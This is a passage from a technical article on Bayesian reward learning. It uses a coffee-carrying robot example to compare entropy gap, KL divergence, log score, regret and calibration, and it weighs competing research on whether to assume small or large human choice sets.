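The actual learner is overconfident if the gap is negative and underconfident if it is positive. If the person's $\beta$ is 1 but the robot assumes 5, then after one slight tilt the robot has 0.06 bits of uncertainty and the ideal learner has 0.84, so the gap is −0.78 bits. If the robot instead assumes $\beta = 0$, its uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the gap is +0.16 bits.

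Jonnavittula and Losey call this difference "risk". They call a learner risk-seeking if the value is negative and risk-averse if it is positive. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, subtract in the opposite order and call the result "entropy change", so a difference of −0.78 becomes an entropy change of +0.78.

An overconfident learner may still favour the right candidate. The robot that assumes $\beta = 5$ favours upright, as the ideal learner does, but more strongly than one tilt justifies.

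### Equal confidence in opposite rewards

Now suppose the ideal learner gives upright 80% and pour 20%, while the actual robot gives upright 20% and pour 80%. The robot could reach this belief if it thinks the person could easily have held the cup level and chose not to. Both beliefs have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the entropy gap is zero even though they favour opposite rewards.

The gap is also a poor warning sign when the evidence is strong. It can never fall below the negative of the ideal learner's entropy, which is only 0.08 bits when the ideal belief is 99%. A robot that is completely certain of the wrong reward would then have a gap of −0.08. A positive gap doesn't guarantee safety either. In one of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the robot was underconfident, with entropy 0.614 higher than that of the correctly informed learner, but its belief was still badly wrong and led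 to worse behaviour.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two beliefs candidate by candidate:

$$D(\text{ideal} \,\|\, \text{actual}) = \sum_r P_{\text{ideal}}(r)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{ideal}}(r)}{P_{\text{actual}}(r)}$$

In the 80/20 example, the ideal learner gives upright four times the probability that the robot does, and $\log_2 4 = 2$. For pour, the ratio is a quarter, and its logarithm is −2. The divergence is therefore 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. It is zero only when the beliefs are identical, and infinite if the robot rules out a candidate that the ideal learner still considers possible. Swapping the two beliefs can change the divergence. For the robot that wrongly assumes $\beta = 5$, it is 1.11 bits in this order but 0.40 bits in reverse.

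If the true reward function is known, the log score measures the accuracy of each belief separately. It is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the learner gave to the truth, so lower scores are better. If the person does want the cup upright, the ideal learner scores 0.32 bits and the robot scores 2.32. An even prior would have scored 1 bit, so the robot would have scored better by ignoring the demonstration.

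A single score depends partly on luck. If the person wants the coffee poured after all, the two scores swap and the robot looks better than the ideal learner. Over many cases where the evidence supports upright at 80%, the ideal learner averages 0.72 bits and the robot 1.92. The difference of 1.2 bits equals the divergence. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that, in general, the average log score of a correct belief is its Shannon entropy, and any other belief adds its divergence from the correct one. A learner therefore can't improve its average score by overstating or understating its confidence.

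The log score penalizes overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out. When the right probability is 80%, stating 90% worsens the average score by 0.064 bits, and stating 70% worsens it by 0.037 bits.

Chan and colleagues use the average log score as their main measure and note that it equals the belief's entropy when the human model is right. When the model is wrong, the two can differ greatly. After one tilt, the belief of the robot that assumes $\beta = 5$ has an entropy of 0.06 bits but an average log score of 1.95.

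### Regret against the ideal belief and against the truth

Divergence and log score don't measure how the robot acts on its belief, so researchers also measure regret, in two versions. Regret against the true reward, defined earlier, compares the robot's policy with the best possible policy. Regret against the ideal belief compares it with the policy the ideal learner would choose. Both are calculated using the true reward function.

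In the 80/20 example, the ideal learner keeps the cup upright and the robot pours. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one 0:

| What the person wants | How often | Ideal learner earns | Robot earns | Regret against the ideal belief | Regret against the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 80% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pour | 20% | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

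Regret against the ideal belief is negative when the person wants the coffee poured, because the evidence happened to be misleading and the robot's mistake cancelled out its effect. Freedman and colleagues use this version of regret, and it was as low as −1.1 in some of their trials. Regret against the true reward can't be negative, because no policy can do better than the best one.

If the ideal belief is correct, its policy has the highest expected reward, so regret against it can't be negative on average over many cases. If the average stayed below zero over enough cases, that would suggest an error in the supposedly ideal learner.

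The two versions differ by the ideal learner's regret, which is 0.2 here. This regret comes from the limits of the evidence, so correcting the robot's mistake would not remove it.

### What different ideal learners know

Jonnavittula and Losey use a learner that knows the person's choice set as their "gold standard", and Freedman and colleagues make the same comparison. It measures how much worse a learner does when it makes a wrong assumption about what the person could have done. Chan and colleagues instead use a learner that knows the person's bias, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, to measure how much worse a learner does when it treats that bias as random noise. They calculate the beliefs exactly in their small simulated worlds, so that approximation errors don't get mixed up with errors about the person.

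When the ideal learner is one that computes the belief exactly, the comparison measures approximation error. The sampling method ValueWalk is close enough to exact to serve as this ideal. In a check on the 3-by-3 grid world, its samples did not differ significantly from those of the older PolicyWalk algorithm for any of the nine rewards.

The most demanding ideal is a learner that knows the true reward function. Its entropy is always zero, so the entropy gap between any learner and this ideal is zero or positive, and no learner could count as overconfident. The divergence from this ideal is more useful than the gap because it equals the log score on the true reward.

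The 2026 grid-world tests by Bajgar and colleagues show how much it matters whether a method is compared with the true reward or with an ideal learner's belief. They scored policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy for the true reward gets 100. The policy planned from ValueWalk's near-exact belief scored 75, losing about 25 points to limited evidence. Their own variational method scored 71, and fewer than 5 of the 29 points it lost came from approximation. The method of Chan and van der Schaar scored −22, and approximation accounted for about 98 of the 122 points it lost.

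The researchers also scored each policy by its average return under the near-exact belief. The best policy for the true reward scored only 64, compared with 112 for the policy planned from that belief. (Scores can exceed 100 because some candidate reward functions offer more than the true one.) The demonstrations had covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the best policy for the true reward did not avoid cells whose rewards were still very uncertain, so a learner with only those demonstrations had no good reason to choose it.

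### Calibration over many cases

A learner is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. One case isn't enough to check this, as *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) notes about forecasts in general. But with many cases whose answers are known, a tester can check calibration without calculating the ideal learner's belief.

Suppose 1,000 people, all with $\beta = 1$, each give one demonstration. Half want the cup upright and half want the coffee poured. About 500 of the demonstrations will be slight tilts. About 366 of those, or 73%, will come from people who want the cup upright. After seeing a slight tilt, a robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ assigns a 73% probability to the person wanting the cup upright, so it is calibrated. A robot that assumes $\beta = 5$ assigns 99.3% but is still right only 73% of the time.

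A robot that ignores every demonstration and always gives each candidate 50% is perfectly calibrated in this population, even though it never learns anything. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes how the average log score splits into calibration loss and refinement loss, which separate poor calibration from a failure to learn. Calibration loss is the divergence between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Refinement loss is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner corrected its probabilities to match those frequencies.

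| Robot | Probability it gives its favoured reward | How often that reward is right | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores demonstrations | 50% (no favourite) | 50% | 0 bits | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Assumes $\beta = 1$ | 73% | 73% | 0 bits | 0.84 bits | 0.84 bits |
| Assumes $\beta = 5$ | 99.3% | 73% | 1.11 bits | 0.84 bits | 1.95 bits |

The overconfident robot has learned as much from the demonstrations as the calibrated one. An engineer could fix its overconfidence by lowering its confidence from 99.3% to 73%, but finding the right correction requires cases where the true reward is known.

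The correction also depends on the population. If 900 of the 1,000 people want the coffee poured, about 315 will tilt the cup slightly, and only 23% of those will want it upright. A robot that starts from an even prior will still assign 73% to upright. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) points out that a Bayesian learner is guaranteed to be reliable over many cases only if both its prior and its model of the data are right. The paper proposes widening the learner's ranges until they contain the truth at the stated rate for every possible true value. This protects against a wrong prior but still requires a correct model of how the data arise, which in reward learning is the human model.

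This stricter standard suits a household robot, which may serve only one person. Good calibration across a population does little to help someone with unusual wishes if the robot is always overconfident about what they want.

### When the ideal learner is wrong too

An ideal learner is right about one fact but may share the actual learner's mistakes about others. For example, if the person mainly wants speed and neither learner's hypothesis space includes a reward for speed, both could become certain of the same wrong reward function. The entropy gap between them would then be zero.

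The experiments of Freedman and colleagues contain a milder version of this problem. Their simulated person always picks the best available option, but they calculate the "correct" belief with the softmax rule, which allows for mistakes. The comparison still isolates the effect of the choice set, since both learners use the same rule, but it doesn't show how confident a learner should be when the person never makes a mistake.

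The choice of ideal learner can even change the sign of the gap. For example, a robot might be 99.3% sure of upright after one tilt by a person who never errs. Its gap is −0.78 bits relative to an ideal learner that assumes $\beta = 1$, so it looks overconfident. An ideal learner that knows the person never errs would be certain after the same tilt. Relative to that learner, the robot's gap is +0.06 bits, so it is slightly underconfident. An entropy gap therefore means little unless researchers state exactly what their ideal learner knows.

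### Substitutes for the ideal learner with real people

A more basic objection is that ideal learners exist only in simulation, where the experimenter decides what the person wants and how they behave. Chan and colleagues chose simulation for this reason. They argue that asking people to write down their reward functions wouldn't solve the problem, because the experimenter would have to interpret the answers using assumptions about human bias, and those assumptions might be wrong too.

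Experimenters can make part of this comparison with real people by assigning them a task. Jonnavittula and Losey asked ten students to teach a robot arm three set tasks, one of which was to carry coffee upright, and treated the reward for each task as the true one. This let them measure the robot's regret and the error in its reward estimate. Their simulations included an ideal learner, but this study did not, because nobody knows every movement a particular student could have made with the joystick. The assigned reward is also only a proxy for what the students wanted, since they may also have cared about finishing quickly.

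Tasks with known rewards can also help a learner estimate a person's bias, which it can then take into account when the reward is unknown. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward* (2019) tested this idea on demonstrators with different biases. Learning the bias generally led to more reward than assuming a fixed one, but learners with access to known rewards didn't always do better than those without. If people make the same mistakes in test tasks as in daily life, such a learner would approximate an ideal learner that knows the person's bias.

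Simulation-based calibration can replace comparison with an ideal learner that computes its beliefs exactly. The tester draws a reward function from the learner's prior, generates a demonstration from it with the human model, runs the learner, and records where the true reward falls within the resulting belief, as a fraction between 0 and 1. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) sets out the procedure and explains that if the learner computes its beliefs exactly, the fractions from many independent runs are spread evenly. If the beliefs are too narrow, too many of the fractions fall near 0 and 1.

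The test needs many runs because a single run can mislead. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that if the tester picks a true value from the centre of the prior, the learner's ranges will tend to contain it more often than they should. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) points out that a learner that simply returns its prior will also pass. Because the simulated people follow the learner's own model of human behaviour, even a perfect result can't show that the model fits real people. The tester could instead generate demonstrations from a simulated person with biases and measure how badly the learner performs, but would have to guess which biases to try.

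The most widely available substitute is behaviour the learner hasn't seen. In the ValueWalk study, Bajgar and colleagues held out 100 demonstrations in each of three control tasks and checked how much probability the learners gave to the expert's actions. With more training data, ValueWalk gave those actions higher probability and its predictions became less uncertain, as they should. The method of Chan and van der Schaar improved consistently in only one task, landing a simulated spacecraft. In that task, it initially gave the expert's actions a typical probability of about 1 in 20,000, although there were only four actions to choose from. The test therefore revealed severe overconfidence without using the true reward.

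The same method's error was much less visible in its predictions in the 2026 grid worlds. Its reward beliefs were about 3.5 times as far from ValueWalk's as the newer variational method's were, but its predictions of behaviour were only about 1.2 times as far away. Comparing predictions fails altogether when a person makes the same mistake every time. If the coffee carrier always tilts the cup because they can't hold it level, a robot that thinks they want it tilted will predict the next tilt just as well as an ideal learner that knows they don't.

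## Mistakes about what the person could have done

Someone who tilts a cup because they can't hold it level gives the same demonstration as someone who wants it tilted. Telling them apart requires knowing each person's choice set (the actions they could have taken), which the robot's designer usually has to guess.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the danger with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. The shopper never notices that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

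Designers will often get the choice set wrong, so it would help to know which kind of error does less harm. Two papers from 2020 give opposite answers. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming the person had fewer options than they actually did, while Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming more.

### The argument for a small choice set

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person could have shown any movement the robot can make. Jonnavittula and Losey describe a person carrying coffee who spills at least 75% of the cup however hard they try. If the robot assumes this person could have spilled any amount, from none to all, the demonstration looks like a deliberate choice to spill. The robot then favours the reward for spilling at every value of $\beta$ above zero.

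Their analysis makes three simplifying assumptions. The person is perfectly rational, so they always choose the best option ($\beta$ is infinite). The robot's assumed set includes the movement it has just seen. No two movements earn the same reward. Under these assumptions, the likelihood of a demonstration given a candidate reward function is 1 if that function ranks it best in the assumed set and 0 otherwise, so each demonstration either leaves a candidate in place or eliminates it.

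A variant of the coffee example shows the effect. The robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the person wants to spill nothing, a little, or everything. The person actually wants to spill nothing, but they can only tilt the cup slightly, which spills a little, or flip it over, so they tilt it slightly.

| Options the robot assumes | Candidates that explain the slight tilt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
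| Tilt or flip (correct) | Spill nothing, spill a little | 1 bit |
| Hold level, tilt or flip (too many) | Spill a little | 0 bits |
| Tilt only (too few) | All three | 1.58 bits |

Proposition 1 in the paper states that a robot is overconfident if it overestimates the person's options and underconfident if it underestimates them. Each extra option is another chance for something to beat the demonstration, so adding options can only eliminate candidate reward functions, and removing options can only let candidates back in.

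Propositions 2 and 3 describe the worst cases. A robot that overestimates what the person could have done can become certain of the wrong reward, as in the second row of the table. The robot can also learn nothing if it underestimates the person's options. When the demonstration is the only option in the set, it is the best option under every reward function, so the robot's belief stays at the prior.

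The same assumptions give a stronger argument for small sets. If a movement is the best of everything the person could do, it is also the best of any smaller selection that includes it. So a robot that underestimates what a perfectly rational person could do never rules out the true reward function, as long as that function started in its hypothesis space.

This guarantee fails once the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot assumes one alternative to the demonstration and $\beta$ is 1. The true reward function scores the demonstration 1 and the alternative 0.9, while a rival scores them 5 and 0. A person with the true reward function would choose the demonstration 52% of the time, and a person with the rival would choose it 99% of the time. If the robot initially considers the two reward functions equally likely, its belief in the true one falls from 50% to 35%, even though the person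 did what they most wanted.

### Why proposition 1 depends on the prior

The proof of proposition 1 uses the number of surviving candidates, but entropy also depends on how the probability is divided among them. If the candidates start out equally likely, the entropy of $n$ survivors is $\log_2 n$ bits, so eliminating candidates always lowers entropy, but with an uneven prior it may not.

Suppose the robot initially assigns 90% probability to "spill nothing", 5% to "spill a little" and 5% to "spill everything", which gives an entropy of 0.57 bits. This time the person's joystick only allows a slight tilt. An ideal learner that accounts for this gains no information from the tilt, so its entropy stays at 0.57 bits. The actual robot's model also includes holding the cup level as an option, so the robot eliminates "spill nothing" when it sees the tilt. The other two candidates both favor a slight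 tilt over a level cup, so they remain, now with 50% each, and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

The robot has overestimated what the person could have done and ended up less confident than the ideal learner, with an entropy gap of +0.43 bits. It has also ruled out the true reward function. Proposition 1 therefore needs a condition on the prior, and it is enough for the prior to give every reward function equal probability.

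### How to build a small set

Jonnavittula and Losey explain that waiting for a person to show everything they can do takes too long, because a person who is trying to teach the robot avoids their worst movements. Their proposition 4 limits how often the worst movement will appear. With two kinds of movement and $\beta = 5$, the chance of seeing the cup flipped over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. The figure depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the value in the running example, the person flips the cup 27% of the time, and the chance of seeing a flip in ten demonstrations is 96%.

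Their algorithm generates the alternatives itself. It starts with the demonstrations and adds altered versions of each one:

- A noisy version bends the path at random, as if the person's hand had slipped on the joystick.
- A sparse version stays close to the original movement but uses less joystick input.
- A steady version also stays close, but with fewer changes of input.

The sparse version comes from solving

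$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|U\|_1^2$$

where $\xi$ is the demonstrated movement, $U$ is a sequence of joystick commands and $g(U)$ is the movement those commands produce. The first term penalizes movements that stray from the demonstration, the second penalizes joystick input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For the steady version, the second term becomes $\lambda \sum_t \|u^t - u^{t-1}\|^2$, which penalizes differences between one command and the next. The robot then updates its belief with the usual softmax formula, using the demonstrations and their altered versions as the choice set.

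Keeping a cup upright with a joystick takes constant small corrections. If the algorithm creates alternatives by leaving some of these out, the cup tips further, so the person's demonstration is more level than most of the alternatives. "Keep upright" then explains the demonstration well, and the robot can learn to hold the cup straighter than the person did.

The method assumes that what people show is the limit of what they can do, which won't be true of everyone. A skilled person who tilts the cup on purpose, to pour away a little coffee, would look like a clumsy person trying to keep it level. The method also has settings, such as $\lambda$, that may need adjusting for each environment.

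### Tests with simulated and real people

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the algorithm in four simulated environments, each with a different limit on the person:

| Environment | Task | The person's limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | Steer a point to a goal and avoid lava | Sees only a small area around the point |
| Cartpole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | Can't change the input quickly |
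| Lander | Land a craft on the moon | Can't change the input quickly |
| Swarm | Take three race cars through an obstacle course | Controls only one car at a time |

The experiments used a short list of candidate reward functions for each environment and varied the simulated person's $\beta$. The learner that assumed the person could do anything had lower entropy than an ideal learner that knew the true choice set. The full algorithm and a simpler version that added only noisy alternatives both had higher entropy than the ideal learner. The pattern in proposition 1 therefore also appeared when the simulated person made mistakes, at least for these limitations and lists of rewards.

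In the user study described earlier, the ten students controlled a seven-jointed robot arm with a two-axis joystick and gave three to five demonstrations of each of the three tasks. In one, they had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, but they couldn't rotate the gripper. In another, they had to stack a marker while the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

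The robot that assumed the students could do anything learned to copy their faults. With the full algorithm, the robot's estimate of the reward was closer to the true one and its regret was lower than with either alternative. Students also rated the full algorithm higher in a survey, and the differences were statistically significant ($p < 0.01$).

The study didn't measure entropy, so it doesn't show whether any of the robots were overconfident. Its error measure used only the mean of the robot's belief, and would have given a broad belief and a narrow one the same score if they had the same mean. The experimenters also built an obstacle into every task that kept people from showing the robot exactly what they wanted. The study therefore didn't test the method on people who can show exactly what they want, and a method that expects hidden limitations is most likely to misread those people.

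### The argument for a large choice set

Freedman and colleagues classify mistakes about the choice set by two features. The first is whether the robot's set leaves out options the person had, includes options the person didn't have, or does both. The second is which sets contain the best option, meaning the option in either set that scores highest under the true reward function. Both sets contain it in the A classes, but only the robot's set does in the B classes.

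They tested five classes in four 20-by-20 grid worlds. The robot starts in the top left corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right. Each square has a lava level from 0 to 1. The robot knows what the goal is worth, but it has to learn how the person feels about lava and about each extra step. To create choice sets, the researchers collected every path that was best under at least one candidate reward function and sampled from those paths at random. They drew six pairs of sets for each class in each grid, or 24 cases per class. The simulated person never made mistakes, but the robot's softmax model allowed for them.

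| Class | Robot's set | Sets that contain the best option | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Both | Overconfident (mean entropy gap −0.256) | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Both | Underconfident (mean entropy gap +0.256) | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Both | Usually overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | Robot's only | Usually underconfident | 0.23 |
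| B3 | Partly overlapping | Robot's only | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

The results for A1 and A2 are the reverse of proposition 1. They are also exact mirror images, because the person makes the same choice from either set if both contain the best option. Swapping the sets then turns a case where the robot assumes the person had too few options into one where it assumes too many, and reverses the sign of both the regret and the entropy gap. Freedman and colleagues prove that the two kinds of error cancel out on average if each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round. Designers don't err so evenly in practice, because they normally include every feasible movement.

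The worst results came from class B3, where regret reached 24.7. Suppose a person can take only two paths, both long and full of lava, and they choose the one with slightly less lava. If the robot includes both in its set of possible paths, it can still see that the person avoided the worse one, even if it wrongly adds several better paths. In one such example, it correctly inferred that the person dislikes lava but wrongly concluded that they like long journeys. In the B3 example, the robot's set omitted the worse path, so the path the person chose was the longest in the set and had the most lava. The robot concluded that the person wanted as much of both as possible, when they actually wanted as little as possible.

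A larger assumed set is more likely to include everything the person could have done. This makes class A2 errors more common and class B3 errors less common, so the paper suggests erring towards a large set.

The evidence for this advice is weak. Freedman and colleagues say that class A2 errors tend to help, but the mean regret of −0.04 is small compared with its standard deviation of 0.49, and the median in every class was 0. The B3 average depends on a few extreme cases, the largest of which accounts for about half of the total. Freedman and colleagues word their suggestion cautiously and say that random choice sets are not a realistic model of people.

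They did test one realistic bias in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the place to finish. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and only the robot considered it. The person therefore gave a long demonstration through lava, and the robot took this as a rejection of the safer path. This is the case mentioned earlier in which the robot was underconfident by 0.614 and still badly wrong, with a regret of 0.67. Overestimating the person's options did harm here, as Jonnavittula and Losey warn, but it made the robot's belief broader instead of narrower.

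### The effect of one imagined option

In the original coffee example, with $\beta = 1$, a robot that knows the correct choice set assigns 73% probability to upright after one slight tilt, and its belief has an entropy of 0.84 bits. If the robot instead assumes an enlarged choice set, this belief can become broader or narrower.

Now suppose the robot imagines one more option, $x$. This adds a term to the denominator of the softmax formula and multiplies the likelihood of the slight tilt under each reward function $r$ by

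$$1 - P(x \mid r,\, \mathcal{C} \cup \{x\})$$

which is the probability that a person with that reward function would have passed up $x$. An imagined option therefore counts most heavily against the candidates that would have made it attractive.

| Imagined option | Score under upright | Score under pour | Belief in upright | Entropy | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct set) | – | – | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0 |
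| Tilt slightly further | 0.9 | 0 | 67% | 0.91 bits | +0.07 bits |
| Tip the cup out slowly | 0 | 1 | 79% | 0.75 bits | −0.09 bits |
| Hold it level | 5 | 0 | 8% | 0.39 bits | −0.45 bits |

Suppose the learner wrongly thinks the person could have tilted the cup slightly further. Someone who wants the cup upright might well have chosen this, since it is nearly as good as the demonstration. The fact that the person didn't choose it therefore counts slightly against upright, and the learner's belief broadens. Now suppose the learner wrongly includes the option of tipping the cup out slowly. This would appeal only to someone who wants to pour, so the fact that the person didn't choose it counts against pour, and the belief narrows around the right answer. Both mistakes belong to class A2 because they make the set of options too large without changing which option is best, but the first makes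 the learner underconfident and the second makes it overconfident.

Jonnavittula and Losey worry that the robot will wrongly assume the person could have held the cup level. Almost anyone who wanted the cup upright would have taken this option, so the robot now assigns a 92% probability to the person wanting to pour.

An unavailable option doesn't always produce overconfidence. Suppose holding the cup level scored only 1.2 under upright. It would still be the best option, but the belief in upright would fall to only 65% and the entropy would rise to 0.94 bits. As the score increases, the robot becomes less sure, until at about 2.2 it is evenly split. Beyond that it favours pour. At about 3.4 it gives pour 73%, so it is as confident as the ideal learner but in the wrong reward. Above 3.4 it is overconfident. This may be why Freedman and colleagues usually found underconfidence in class B2,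 while Jonnavittula and Losey found overconfidence when they gave the robot a set that was too large. With a perfectly rational person the transition isn't gradual, because any better option eliminates the candidate at once.

The table also shows what happens when the robot overlooks something the person can do. Its belief is then 73%, which is overconfident if the person can tilt the cup slightly further (the correct belief is 67%) and underconfident if they can tip the cup out slowly (the correct belief is 79%).

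A B3 error combines both mistakes. Suppose the robot imagines that the person can hold the cup level and also forgets that they might flip it over. The slight tilt is now the worst option in the set for someone who wants the cup upright, so the robot assigns pour a probability of 97%, with an entropy of only 0.22 bits. Putting the flip back reduces the overconfidence, but the probability only falls to 92% because the robot still imagines that the person can hold the cup level.

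### Which recommendation to follow

The two papers agree more about regret than about entropy. If a person can't hold the cup level and the robot includes every feasible movement, the robot's set is too large and contains a better option than any the person has (class B2). If the robot instead uses a small set drawn only from movements the person can make, the demonstration is the best option in both the robot's set and the person's (class A1). Freedman and colleagues report a mean regret of 0.23 for B2 and 0.04 for A1, so their own figures suggest the small set is better for this person. The difference is modest given how much the results vary, and the average for random sets may not hold for a particular person.

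The comparison changes if the person can do whatever they want to show. The robot's error is then A1 if its set is too small and A2 if it is too large. The experiments found almost no difference in regret between the two. A large set also guards against the severe B3 errors, but only if it includes the bad options that the person had.

Jonnavittula and Losey have good support for using a small set of options when a person's limitations keep them from showing what they want. Their propositions apply to perfectly rational people, and the first also needs a suitable prior. Freedman and colleagues show that the type of error matters much more than the size of the set, and that a robot can infer the opposite of what is correct if the demonstration is the worst option it considers. Their results give much weaker support for a general rule of using large sets.

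Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm avoids the worst B3 errors by filling the set of alternatives with clumsier versions of the demonstration. But it doesn't guarantee that the person could have produced every alternative. A random change to the path might keep the cup more level than the person can, which would bring back a little of the "hold it level" problem.

### The same problem in economics

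Economists also infer preferences from choices, usually those of shoppers, and often don't know which products a shopper considered. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) explains that the basic argument from choices to preferences then fails, because a choice depends on both what someone wants and what was available to them.

*A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2021) describes two common solutions, one of which resembles the small-set approach. The economist uses a "sufficient set" of things the same shopper has chosen at other times. These were presumably available, so the set should lie inside the true choice set. With the softmax rule, which economists call the logit model, the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available. *Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity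 using Sufficient Sets* (Griffith, Crawford and Iaria) uses this property to estimate preferences without knowing the full choice set.

However, *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (2022) points out that using an arbitrary subset of the true choice set doesn't generally lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. Daniel McFadden showed in 1978 that the calculation needs a correction for how likely the economist was to pick that subset after each possible choice. In July 2022, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria corrected an error in their formula in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* by requiring sufficient sets to be "symmetric" among their elements.

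This criticism seems to apply to the coffee robot too. A robot might always compare a demonstration with a slightly clumsier version of it, so that it compares a slight tilt of the cup with a larger tilt, and a larger tilt with a flip. Every comparison between the two tilts would then favour the slight one, whatever the person wants, because the robot makes that comparison only after seeing a slight tilt. The algorithm of Jonnavittula and Losey builds its alternatives in a similar way and has no such correction, so it may lean towards rewards that favour careful, effortful movements. That would have been an advantage in their user study, where the students wanted more careful movements than they could produce.

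The other solution in the 2021 survey is to average over the choice sets the person might have had. Suppose the coffee robot thinks it equally likely that the person can or can't hold the cup level. The average likelihood of a slight tilt is then 0.37 under upright and 0.24 under pour. The robot gives upright a probability of 61%, and its belief has 0.97 bits of entropy, so it is less sure than the ideal learner but still favours the right reward. Neither of the 2020 papers tests this approach. It requires a prior over what people can do, which might be just as hard to get right as the choice set itself.

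### Later work on people with limited options

Nobody appears to have tested the two recommendations against each other since. A fair test would need to include some people who can show the robot exactly what they want and others who can't, and to measure the robot's confidence as well as its regret. More recent papers deal with related problems.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, study people who know what to do but have to work through a restrictive interface, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time. Their method doesn't need a model of the person's choice set, because the robot ignores the person's actions and learns only how close each situation is to the goal. It then looks for a faster way to get there. A real robot arm using this method picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds when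 it copied the person.

This approach assumes that the person reaches the right goal by an inefficient route. In the coffee task, the route matters too. A slightly tilted cup would still count as progress towards the table, and the robot has no separate way to tell that the person would have preferred the cup level. The method estimates confidence only in its measure of progress, so it can't show whether a belief about what the person wants is too narrow.

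In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) have the robot treat every action within some radius of a demonstrated action as something the person may have meant to do, then look for a simple policy that fits. The designer chooses the radius. At zero the robot copies the person exactly, and with no limit it can ignore them. Intermediate values worked best in their tests, and they suggest a larger radius for beginners than for experts. These nearby actions are guesses about what the person intended, whereas a choice set contains what the person could have done, so the result doesn't settle how large a choice set should be. The training method also rewards the robot for being decisive, so a confident policy doesn't imply strong evidence.

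A robot can also ask for help, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The paper points out that if demonstrations show no concern for some feature of a task, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about it or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot explains which features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that address them. This would help with someone carrying coffee who forgot about the cup's angle. But someone who can't hold the cup level would tilt it again, so the robot would need to ask a different kind of question, such as which of two recorded movements they prefer.

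## Why more evidence can make a wrong belief more certain

The coffee robot that wrongly assumes the person could hold the cup level becomes more certain of the wrong reward with every demonstration. After one slight tilt, it gives "pour" a probability of 92%. A second tilt raises this to 99.3%, and after five tilts the odds are more than 200,000 to 1. A flip counts even more strongly in favour of pour, and the person can only tilt or flip the cup.

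### The nearest candidate wins

Each candidate reward function, combined with the human model, predicts how often the person will choose each option. The learner's model is misspecified if no candidate's predictions match what the person does. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a poor choice of prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. More data generally don't reduce the effect of a misspecified model.

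The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare two beliefs, can also measure how far a candidate's predictions are from the person's real behaviour:

$$D(r) = \sum_c P_{\text{true}}(c)\,\log_2\frac{P_{\text{true}}(c)}{P(c \mid r)}$$

Bayes' theorem multiplies a candidate's probability by $P(c \mid r)$ for each choice $c$. In logarithms, these multiplications become additions, and over many independent choices the average addition settles down. One candidate then gains on another at a steady rate, equal to the difference between their divergences. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the resulting approximation, which in bits is

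$$P(r \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) \;\propto\; P(r)\; 2^{-n\,(D(r) - D_{\min})}$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the smallest divergence of any candidate. For the coffee robot, the numbers are:

| | Hold level | Slight tilt | Flip | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | 0% | 73% | 27% | – |
| What "upright" predicts | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4 bits |
| What "pour" predicts | 21% | 21% | 58% | 1.0 bits |

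Pour and upright both describe this person badly, but upright is worse by 4.3 bits per demonstration. A typical demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favour of pour by about 20.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the belief ends up confined to a particular set of candidates, which he called the asymptotic carrier. These are the candidates with the smallest divergence. If $\Theta^*$ is that set and $\theta$ is a candidate, then for any distance $\eta > 0$,

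$$P\big(\text{distance from } \theta \text{ to } \Theta^* > \eta \mid c_1,\dots,c_n\big) \to 0$$

The set depends on the model, the prior and the person's real behaviour. Its members only have to be closer to the truth than the other candidates, so they can still be far from it.

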